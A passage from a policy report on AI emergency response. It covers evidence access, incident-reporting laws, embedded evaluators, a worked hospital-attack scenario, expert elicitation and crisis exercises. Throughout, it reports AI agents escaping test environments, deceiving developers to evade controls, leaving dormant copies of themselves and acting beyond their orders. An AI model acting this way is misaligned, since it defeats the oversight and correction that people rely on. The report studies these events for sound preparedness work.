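After repeated false calls, experts may stop answering and ministers may only skim their advice. That would make a false call more expensive than the £0.5 million in the calculation. If each one meant that advice could avert 1% less harm in the next real emergency, that would add £2 million to its cost and raise the threshold from 0.25% to 1.25%.

The 1% is a guess, but even this higher threshold is far below the 9% chance that an alert that has passed screening is real. The objection is therefore a weak reason to ignore such an alert, though it is a better reason to keep the early steps small and quiet. A paid rota would spread the burden. Experts would also lose less credibility if they gave the probability with every call. A minister told that the chance is about 9% should expect roughly ten false alarms for every real emergency, and so has less reason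 to feel misled by them.

The seriousness of the problem depends mostly on the number of alerts. With 20 a year, the screening described above would activate the body about twice a year, and the false alarms would be useful practice. With 1,000 a year, it would activate the body about twice a week, which part-time professors would not put up with for long. Criminals could also send false reports to exhaust the experts before an attack. The body would then need stricter screening and more paid staff on watch, but it should not simply wait longer before convening anyone.

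## Getting the evidence from AI companies

Paid staff on watch can pick up an alert within minutes, but they may have little evidence to examine, because the company that built the model usually holds most of it. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent nine days agreeing terms with OpenAI and later waited another 12 days for a fuller set of records. Advisers with a day or two to help a minister need a faster way to get evidence.

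### What advisers need on the first day

| Evidence | What it would tell them | Who holds it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including the model's written reasoning | What the model did and seemed to be trying to do | The AI company; victims and cloud companies have their own partial records | Trade secrets, customers' private data, gaps in the records |
| The model, or a safe copy | What it could do next, and whether a fix works | The AI company, unless anyone can download the model | The risk that someone steals the copy or that it escapes |
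| Deployment records | Where the model is running and what it can reach | The AI company, cloud companies and business customers | Confidentiality agreements, and records spread over several countries |
| Computing power | How the model behaves under test, and what is in the logs | AI and cloud companies, some governments | Cost, and dependence on the company under scrutiny |
| Staff who can answer questions | Which records matter and what the company has already tried | The AI company | Lawyers' advice, confidentiality rules, fear of dismissal |

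Companies have shared much of this evidence when there was no urgency. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI.

A company's logs matter most when advisers need to know whether a model is working against the people trying to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental loss of control, which automatic cut-offs can often end, from adversarial loss of control, in which the system adapts and may leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. The framework does not cover detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher argues that a response should still work if they go badly. But responders can hardly choose between his strategies for the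 two kinds without evidence of which one they face, and much of that evidence would be in the company's logs.

Advisers could test a model on the company's own machines, which avoids creating another copy that could be stolen. But the company could then see what they asked and perhaps guess what they suspected.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) provide a useful checklist for deployment records. Their plan for preventing loss of control covers where a system operates and for what purpose, which tools and resources it can use, and what it has permission to do with them. A model that can only draft letters for a hospital is much less worrying than the same model with an administrator's password, even though both would score the same on any test of ability.

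Trade secrets are the hardest obstacle to remove, because the details of how a company trained a model may explain why it misbehaves and also be valuable to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Most of those arguments are about publication, though. A company can show a training record to six cleared advisers without showing it to its rivals, provided that the confidentiality rules exist before the emergency.

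Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, is easier to work around. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers may direct the internal investigation, and its conclusions may then be privileged, but the logs generally are not, because telling a lawyer about a fact doesn't make the fact privileged. Advisers should therefore ask for the raw records first, even though they will lose time working out what the company may already know.

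Other investigations can also make evidence harder to get. Police may hold a server that the advisers want, and the engineers who know most may not speak frankly if their words could be used at a trial. By mid-November, OpenAI faced a lawsuit from California over the Hugging Face attack and an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission.

### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws give governments a first notice, though only some of them apply to frontier models.

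| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Within what time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of infrastructure | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
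| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that have signed its safety chapter | The same | The same | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
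| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of large frontier models | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

On the most natural reading, Article 73 is formally in force but does not yet require anyone to report. Its general start date was 2 August 2026, and it is outside the chapter on high-risk systems that the EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed. But the duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems will not apply until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

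This matters less for frontier emergencies than it might seem, because Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models directly. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The code of practice is a voluntary way of complying with it. A company that hasn't signed the code still has to report without undue delay, but it can argue about what "undue" means.

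California's law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or bodily injury, as Stix and colleagues note. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. It might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. But the deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could take most of the 15 days allowed for reporting an incident to decide whether the attack met those conditions.

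The reporting periods also start only when the company discovers or becomes aware of an incident. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach at least 29 days after recording it. A 72-hour limit would have cut that delay by at least 26 days, and a 15-day limit by at least 14, but neither would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

None of these laws requires anyone to pass a report to an expert body. In California, the emergency office may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't have to. In the EU, a national authority that receives a report under Article 73 must notify the Commission immediately, but neither has a duty to send it to the scientific panel. New York's new office may hire experts of its own. Otherwise, the officials who receive a report have to recognise its importance and know whom to call. A duty to copy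 every urgent report to the expert body's watch desk would cost almost nothing, and the experts would no longer depend on officials to alert them.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require companies to give first notice sooner and for more kinds of events. Before releasing a frontier system, a provider would write a "national security case" explaining why the system is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the provider would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. For example, if the document claimed that agents could not leave their test environment, the provider would have to report a single escape even if no one was hurt.

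A 24-hour deadline isn't outlandish, since the EU's main cybersecurity law already requires many important companies to give an early warning within that time and a fuller report later. But the proposal depends on what companies claim in their documents. Vague claims would lead to few reports, while detailed ones could lead to more than two experts on watch can read.

A clearer definition of loss of control would help, but it could be too broad or too narrow. Stix and colleagues quote an American bill that counts any system operating beyond the scope its designers intended, which could include trivial mistakes. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, regaining control is extremely costly or has no clear path, depending on the edition, and a first report at that stage would come very late. An expert body needs to hear about events that are still fairly easy to contain, which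 Stix and colleagues call deviations, at least when the same failure could recur in a more capable model.

### Emergency powers to obtain more than a report

A first notice tells advisers that something has happened. To get the logs and the engineers, a government needs either the company's consent or a power to insist. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need in an AI crisis. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary of the centre's report for the law firm Burges Salmon, the centre wanted an AI bill to let ministers do three things during one:

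- obtain information from AI companies;
- direct what the companies do; and
- restrict access to AI models if necessary.

It also wanted companies to report serious incidents, and it wanted regular exercises with the leading AI companies taking part.

The first two powers would help an expert body most. Ministers could use them to order a company to hand over its logs, stop deleting records, keep named engineers available and run the advisers' tests on its own computers. The third is a way to act on the body's advice, and a government should use it with the most care because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model. It is also the power a British government could most easily enforce against an American company, because the government could act on networks and firms inside the UK.

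TechRound reports that Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the backing of 11 MPs. The amendment would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. The bill was at report stage in the Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. A shutdown power is of limited use if ministers can't find out which data centre the model is in, so the centre's package seems better designed than a shutdown power alone.

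Work at RAND, an American research organisation, supports settling such things early. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 22 October 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response. It calls for a detailed response plan and the ability to analyse AI systems rapidly to be in place before a crisis. According to Gruetzemacher, another 2025 RAND paper, by Boudreaux and others, argues that planning for loss of control is urgent and outlines the institutions such planning needs.

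Four runs of one fictional crisis are weak evidence of how a real one would go. Exercises are better for finding gaps, such as nobody knowing which official has the authority to demand a company's logs. A plan could name that official and include a draft order that needs only a company's name and a signature.

Even when a power to demand evidence is well drafted, a company can comply slowly or send the experts more files than they can review. An official who doesn't know what records exist may also ask for the wrong ones. Someone who already knows the company's systems could tell the government what to demand, and since September two AI companies have begun to give such people access.

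### The embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and companies choose their own auditors.

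Such access would be much better than what evaluators had before. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). Outsiders also tended to see only finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

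The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this was not accurate for all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Its principles for assessors also include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

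Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and with the consultancy Accenture, its first embedded evaluator. Accenture is an awkward choice because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, and a group of evaluators had published an open letter against that kind of commercial tie. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly and is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding.

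On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and test its monitoring. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit, has a six-week pilot on the company's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers.

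Depending on the assessment, the four firms assessing OpenAI can use source code, training data, intermediate versions of models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

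Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and in many cases approves the individual researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more positive in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, since six weeks on a selected subject with a list of approved colleagues is useful access but isn't much like being an employee.

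In an emergency, the assessors' greatest value might be their familiarity with the company. They would already know which logs exist, what the monitoring misses and which engineer to ask for. A government could learn more from them, in less time, than from newcomers reading the same files.

The present terms do not seem to be written for emergencies. OpenAI lists scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication among the subjects of its protocols, but not alerting a government. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can tell readers when OpenAI has refused. The rule protects the company from gossip and may make the reports more accurate, but a minister with a day to decide could not wait for confirmation.

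Separate rules for publishing and for warning would solve much of this. An assessor who saw signs of an emergency could brief the government's expert body in confidence at once, and the company could check the wording of any public report later. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, already recommends clear mechanisms for escalating concerns, along with continuous assessment and detailed reports at least quarterly. The companies would have to accept that a warning might be wrong. They may also want evaluators to work at only one company at a time, a restriction that Reuters says has been under discussion. This would guard against leaks but leave fewer people able to compare two companies' models if both models misbehaved.

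Voluntary access also depends on staff feeling free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even so, the dismissals may make engineers hesitate to call an outside assessor in an emergency.

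### Penalties, protection and early disclosure

California's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that investigators with legal powers can learn more than a company discloses publicly. The attorney general announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. His complaint, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The complaint came 47 days after the subpoena, though, and an ordinary subpoena is unlikely to produce evidence on the first day.

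The suit also illustrates the main objection to compulsion. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. The attorney general would presumably answer that OpenAI misled people, which the complaint also alleges. Even so, another company's lawyers might conclude that saying less is safer.

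A simple model shows when they would be right. Let *R* be what a company loses once an incident is known, through lawsuits and lost customers. Let *q* be the chance that the incident would come out anyway, and *F* the penalty for having hidden it. A company that cares only about money reports when

R < q × (R + F)

Suppose *R* is $50 million and *q* is 50%. The penalty for hiding the incident must then exceed $50 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which would be enough only if the company thought it had more than a 98% chance of being found out.

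Raising the penalty is one way to make reporting cheaper than hiding an incident. Embedded assessors do this by raising *q*. At *q* = 80%, a penalty of $12.5 million would be enough. A government can also reduce what a company loses by reporting. If early reporters lost only $25 million while those who hid an incident still risked the full $50 million, any penalty would make reporting cheaper at *q* = 50%. The figures are invented, and companies have other motives, including not wanting their models to hurt people. But the model suggests that governments can combine penalties and protection, since each makes the other more effective.

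Aviation has combined mandatory and confidential voluntary reporting for decades. American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. For lesser events, pilots and other staff can report to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, provided they have had a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

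NASA's independence from the regulator helps make the system credible, and an advisory body that cannot fine anyone could play a similar role. But anonymity would work badly in AI, because a report about a very large training run could come from only a handful of companies, while thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake. Aviation's protection also mostly covers individuals, whereas the main worry in AI is what companies will hide.

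Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, make a related case for outside researchers. Many of these researchers do not report the flaws they find in AI systems because they lack legal protection and a good way to report them. The paper offers legal wording that companies can adopt to protect good-faith research and proposes a centre to route reports to every affected developer. This would help with flaws in released models, but outsiders can rarely observe a company's internal tests.

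A sensible law might require a company to send the expert body a brief notice within 24 hours, let it correct the notice later without penalty, and bar regulators from using the notice itself as evidence. The company would still be liable for what its model did, and regulators could prove that from other records. A company that failed to send a notice would face a heavy fine. The protection would somewhat reduce trust in the experts, because people may suspect them of keeping a company's secrets. Publishing the number of notices each quarter would ease that suspicion without revealing any company's weaknesses to attackers.

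Employees also need protection, since they may know about an escape before their managers acknowledge it. SB 53 already forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not mention outside assessors or an expert body. Adding the body's watch desk to that list would protect these staff when they call the people best able to understand their report.

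## Producing advice within hours and days

A minister will want an answer long before the experts have read all the evidence. An emergency body therefore has to give advice in instalments, at times it has promised, and each instalment has to be useful even if the next one corrects it.

### The first three days

Suppose three English hospitals lose access to their patient records at 07:00 on a Monday. They use the same software as 137 other hospitals, and the supplier needs three days to produce a tested fix. The intruder tried thousands of routes at once, which suggests an AI agent, so the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls the expert body. The health minister must decide whether to disconnect the other hospitals until the fix is ready. All the details are invented, and the hours count from the first failure.

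| | Hour 2 | Hour 12 | Hour 24 | Hour 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minister's question** | What can I safely do now? | Should I disconnect every hospital tonight? | Is it over? | Can the hospitals reconnect? |
| **Facts known** | Three hospitals are down, all with the same software | A fourth is down; logs show an AI agent; two of three AI companies say it is not theirs | The third company has closed a criminal's account, but attempts to break in continue | The fix works in tests; no attempts for 30 hours |
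| **Competing explanations** | Criminals, a foreign state, an escaped model, a faulty update | Criminals directing an agent, a state, an escaped agent | The criminals have switched models, or copies of the agent are running without them | The attack has ended, or an intruder is waiting in a network nobody has searched |
| **Options and likely effects** | Close the supplier's remote access: little disruption, may slow an attack. Preserve all logs: almost no cost | Disconnect all 136: nearly stops the spread, cancels 9,000 appointments a day. Disconnect the 60 that can work on paper: protects under half, cancels 2,000 | Stay offline: another 9,000 cancellations. Reconnect: restores care but exposes hospitals without the fix | Reconnect in groups of 20: takes a week, limits the damage from a mistake. Reconnect all: restores care today |
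| **Confidence** | Low about the cause; high that these steps do little harm | Low: about a 20% chance of a widespread attack | High that it is not over; moderate that criminals began it | High that the fix works; moderate that no intruder remains |
| **Next update** | Hour 12, or after any new attack | Hour 24 | Hour 36, then every 12 hours | After the first group reconnects |

Two hours into an emergency, the minister will ask who is responsible, and the experts won't know. Players faced the same problem in Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which they advised the US president. Smith and colleagues report that the scenario opened with an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Players thought that an attack by China would call for military preparations against China, while an attack by a rogue AI agent would call for rapid cooperation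 with China. Because the United States could hardly do both, some players looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The advice at hour 2 should mostly be steps like these. Players called them "no-regret" options, which understates the risk slightly, because isolating a data centre would hurt any hospital that relied on it. Closing the supplier's remote access for a day is easier to defend, since the hospitals can manage without it.

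Players also wanted to know what attacks might come next, which systems the government could switch off without shutting down everything, and what the side effects would be. A standing body could prepare much of this before an emergency. Chatham House recommends keeping "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreements ready so that governments needn't negotiate from scratch in a crisis. Simpler preparations, such as a list of hospitals that can run on paper records for a day, would probably be more useful on the first night.

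The competing explanations can overlap. The American guidance on agent incidents treats an agent's actions as "uninstructed" only if neither its operator nor an attacker directed them, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In the hospital case, criminals might have started an agent that then went beyond its orders. The minister would need to know about both the criminals and the agent's uninstructed actions, because arresting the criminals would not stop copies of the agent that no longer depend on them.

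### A specimen of first-day advice

The advice at hour 12 could fit on one page:

> To the Health Secretary, Monday 19:00. You asked whether to disconnect the remaining 136 hospitals tonight. There is about a 20% chance that the attack will become widespread (more than 20 hospitals) in the next 24 hours. We have low confidence in this figure, as the five experts' estimates were 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%. An AI agent broke into all four hospitals (high confidence). Criminals are probably directing it (about 70%), but it may belong to a foreign state (15%) or have escaped from a company's test (15%). One AI company has not yet answered our questions. Disconnecting all 136 hospitals would nearly rule out further spread but cancel about 9,000 appointments a day. Disconnecting only the 60 that can work on paper would cancel about 2,000 and leave 76 exposed. Your department estimates that disconnecting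 all 136 does less harm than waiting if the chance of a widespread attack is above 15%. Two experts put the chance below that because they believe the fourth hospital had missed a security update that most others have installed. If they are right, waiting is better. The NCSC is checking and expects an answer by midnight. We will send our next advice at 07:00 on Tuesday, or within an hour of any new attack.

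The last paragraph may be the most useful, because the minister learns from it which fact could change the answer and when she will have it. She could have the hospitals prepare to disconnect, then make the final decision at midnight.

The department's 15% comes from the same rule as the threshold for calling the experts, *p* > *C* / *L*, where *C* is the harm from a day offline and *L* is the harm that disconnecting would prevent if the attack were going to spread. Officials who know about cancelled operations should supply *C*, because AI specialists could only guess.

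Giving a probability, such as a 20% chance that an attack will spread, is clearer than saying it "might" spread, though a minister may complain that 20% isn't an answer. If the experts wrote "might", one official could read this as 5% and another as 50%, and they would discover the difference only when they disagreed about what to do.

### Getting estimates from a group

An open discussion is a poor way to produce the 20%, since the first confident speaker can influence everyone else's figure. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) reduces this problem by having the experts write down their views before they hear anyone else's:

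1. Each expert reads the same evidence and privately writes an estimate, with reasons.
2. A facilitator shows the group all the estimates, and the experts discuss why they differ.
3. Each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. The facilitator combines the second estimates mathematically.

For a quantity such as the number of hospitals at risk, the facilitator asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, which helps counter overconfidence. A practised group could probably answer one question in an hour: 15 minutes for the first estimates, 25 for discussion, 10 for the second estimates and 10 for writing up the result.

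The evidence for the method is encouraging but does not come from emergencies. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight groups to predict 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled judgements were almost always better than those of individuals, and the discussion round improved the results further, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. The participants worked remotely, as many emergency advisers would, but they were not responding to a crisis at the same time. The study also did not compare IDEA with an ordinary committee meeting, so it is stronger evidence for asking several people and letting them revise their answers than for choosing IDEA over other procedures.

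*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies IDEA to AI as well, using it to estimate the numbers in risk models, such as how much a given capability would change the chance of harm. Nobody yet knows how accurate those estimates are.

Experts sometimes disagree because they have understood the question differently. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of expert judgement in clinical trials, found that such misreadings can produce major discrepancies. In the hospital case, the expert who said 60% might have counted attempted break-ins while the others counted only successful ones. The experts would discover this in ten minutes of discussion, but someone who saw only the average of their five numbers would not.

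### Turning five estimates into one

There are several ways to combine 5, 10, 20, 40 and 60%, and they give different answers. The mean is 27%, because the two high estimates pull it up. The median, or middle estimate, is 20%. A third method pools the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Odds for 20%, for example, are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The facilitator multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

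pooled odds = (0.053 × 0.111 × 0.25 × 0.667 × 1.5)^(1/5) ≈ 0.27

pooled probability = 0.27 / 1.27 ≈ 21%

All three figures are above the department's 15% threshold, so the choice of method does not affect the answer. But two of the five experts gave estimates below the threshold. If the advice gave only the pooled figure, the minister would not know that these two had noticed a fact that might reverse the answer.

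The choice of method can also matter a great deal. Suppose the most sceptical expert had said 0.1% instead of 5%. The median would still be 20% and the mean would fall only to 26%, but the pooled odds would now give about 11%, which is below the threshold. An estimate of exactly zero would make the pooled figure zero whatever the other experts thought. A body that picks its method after seeing the estimates can therefore pick the one that gives the conclusion it wants. For the first day the median is probably the safest choice, because one extreme estimate cannot move it far. But the median ignores how extreme an estimate is even when it comes from the only expert who has read the relevant log, so the reasons should always accompany the numbers.

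The body could instead give more weight to experts who have done well on test questions. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) warns that this adds considerably to everyone's work and often gives all the weight to a small minority of experts, sometimes to just one. The body would have no time for it on the first day, and good test questions about escaped AI models would be hard to write. Equal weights are crude, but the body would not have to justify them during an emergency.

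Simple pooling methods also assume that the experts judge independently. Five people who have read the same incomplete logs, and perhaps trained in the same two laboratories, may together know little more than two people would. If their second estimates all move to 20% after the discussion, that agreement should not count as five independent confirmations. Publishing the first estimates as well would show how much of the agreement came from the discussion.

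### Agreeing on the wording

A group can combine estimates without a vote, but it still has to agree on what the rest of the page says.

| Rule | Speed | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Slow when opinions differ, since one member can hold up the page | Warnings that members softened to win over the last objector |
| Majority with recorded dissent | Minutes for the vote, and dissenters can write while others finish the text | How strongly each side holds its view, unless the page gives the numbers |
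| Chair's summary | Fastest | Who disagreed, and how much of the text is the chair's own opinion |

Groups under pressure can agree quickly, but quick agreement may not be a good sign. The Conversation's *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (2025) reports that players in a RAND Europe game about regulating AI in health care typically reached a consensus within minutes. They may already have shared the same view, or some may have gone along with the first reasonable proposal. Having members record their estimates privately before discussion would help to distinguish these two cases.

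A summary by the chair is enough at hour 2, when only a few experts are on the line and almost nobody would oppose the steps they advise. From hour 12, the group should vote and print any dissent, because the minister may by then be choosing between two serious harms. A dissent needs only two or three sentences, and the body could limit it to 100 words and set a deadline half an hour before delivery so that it doesn't delay the advice.

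### People who can start at once

None of this works unless the experts answer the phone. One post that somebody fills day and night takes about five full-time employees, since there are 8,760 hours in a year and a person who works 37 hours a week for 45 weeks covers 1,665 of them:

8,760 / 1,665 ≈ 5.3

Keeping two experts on watch would therefore require ten or eleven employees, roughly a tenth of the technical staff of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). These employees could do other work on quiet shifts. It would be cheaper to have one person awake and a second on call at home, which halves the night work but may delay the response by half an hour when both are needed.

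The watch can give the advice at hour 2. For hour 12, the body will need specialists in the model, the software and the kind of harm, and most of them will come from its surge roster. The roster must be much longer than the team. If six specialists are needed and each person on the list has a 60% chance of being free, a list of 12 produces a full team 84% of the time and a list of 16 does so 98% of the time. This assumes that experts are busy or free independently of one another and that any six would do. But many experts are away at the same time in August and during large conferences, and the body will want a particular mix of specialties.

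Conflicts of interest shorten the list further. The American players in Robot Insurgency pointed out that AI talent is concentrated in private companies, and some suggested a rapid partnership with the AI laboratories. Engineers from a rival company could explain how an agent works, but they should not judge whether the government ought to withdraw it. The body could let them answer technical questions and leave the estimates to others.

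Security clearance is the step a government can speed up least. Britain's highest routine level of vetting usually takes months, so an expert who lacks it when an emergency begins will not get it within days. Clearing everyone on the roster to that level would be expensive and would put off some good people. A sensible compromise is to clear a core of perhaps ten specialists to that level and give the rest a lower clearance, with a written rule on what they may see. The core can then read the secret intelligence and ask the others questions that do not reveal it.

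Paid release is simpler. The body signs a contract with each expert's employer and pays a small yearly retainer, plus a daily rate during an emergency. In return, the employer agrees to release the expert within, say, four hours. Most of SAGE's scientists had no such arrangement. The contract should also cover child care, a phone secure enough for the work, and someone to take over the expert's teaching. It should set a maximum shift length, because people who have been awake for 30 hours make bad estimates. A three-day emergency therefore needs two teams working 12 hours each, with an overlap for handover.

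The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (12 October 2026) announced that the NCSC and AISI were examining how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It acknowledged that such an incident could develop faster and spread more widely than those governments have prepared for, and that responding would require new expertise. It did not give staff numbers or a deadline for advice.

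### What the exercises of 2025 and 2026 tested

Governments and researchers ran many AI crisis exercises in these two years, but few tested how quickly anyone could produce advice. RAND's format is the most common. In it, 10 to 16 people play senior officials for two hours, in two turns, while a facilitator leads the discussion and staff take notes. The players need no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups.

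In Robot Insurgency, the second turn takes place a week after the first, when the government already knows that rogue AI agents carried out the attack. The game therefore skips the week in which expert advisers would have done most of their work, so it is better evidence of what officials would ask than of how quickly anyone could answer. But the questions came only partly from current or former officials, since 33 of the 50 players were analysts.

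RAND found a similar problem in seven two-hour games played between June 2025 and April 2026, according to *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. Players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited American anger about AI and ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to decide quickly enough who was responsible and how to respond.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-backed developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. Without agreed thresholds, the players spent time debating whether this was a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess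 the model and had to rely on the developer's account. In the second turn, an open-weight model with equal abilities and few safeguards appeared, and the government lost whatever influence it had gained by dealing with the first company.

These results support having a standing body, but not very strongly. Players who discover that they lack information will naturally say they want more of it, and RAND did not run the same scenario with a second group that had expert advisers. Such a comparison would be easy to arrange. At the start of the second turn, one group could receive a page of advice like the specimen, and observers could time both groups and compare their decisions.

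Another design has features worth copying. France's cybersecurity agency wrote a scenario for an exercise at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025). Opportunists attacked a finance company, a state-sponsored group attacked an airport, and the first phase of the plot took place before play began. Experts who settled on one explanation too early would have missed one set of attackers.

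NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026 lasted seven days and involved about 1,800 people. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that teams defended digital versions of their own countries for the first time, and that Ireland's team of more than 90 included health service staff, lawyers and 18 people from the electricity company ESB. One of the two Irish networks failed for 10 or 15 minutes before the team recovered it. An exercise like this is much closer to the strain of a real emergency than a two-hour tabletop exercise. But AI played a surprisingly small part in it, and the teams were practising cyber defence rather than advising ministers.

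An exercise for an expert body should run in real time for at least 24 hours. The experts would receive incomplete logs, one AI company would answer late, and a real minister would take the experts' calls at hours 2, 12 and 24. The minister would practise acting on a 20% chance, and the experts would learn which questions the minister asks first. Some exercises should turn out to be false alarms, so that players don't come to assume the alarming explanation is always right.

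Britain's biggest home defence exercise in decades, planned for 2027, is an opportunity to test whether an AI company's duty engineer and a government's duty expert can reach each other at three in the morning. The exercise, Albiston Shadow, will last several days and probably involve ministers and hundreds of officials, according to LBC's *UK to hold biggest home defence exercise in decades*. The scenario is secret, though it could include cyberattacks. AI companies also rehearse, and OpenAI says its teams work through crisis scenarios, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. But if companies and governments rehearse separately, they will not test whether they can reach each other.

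### AI tools for the advisers

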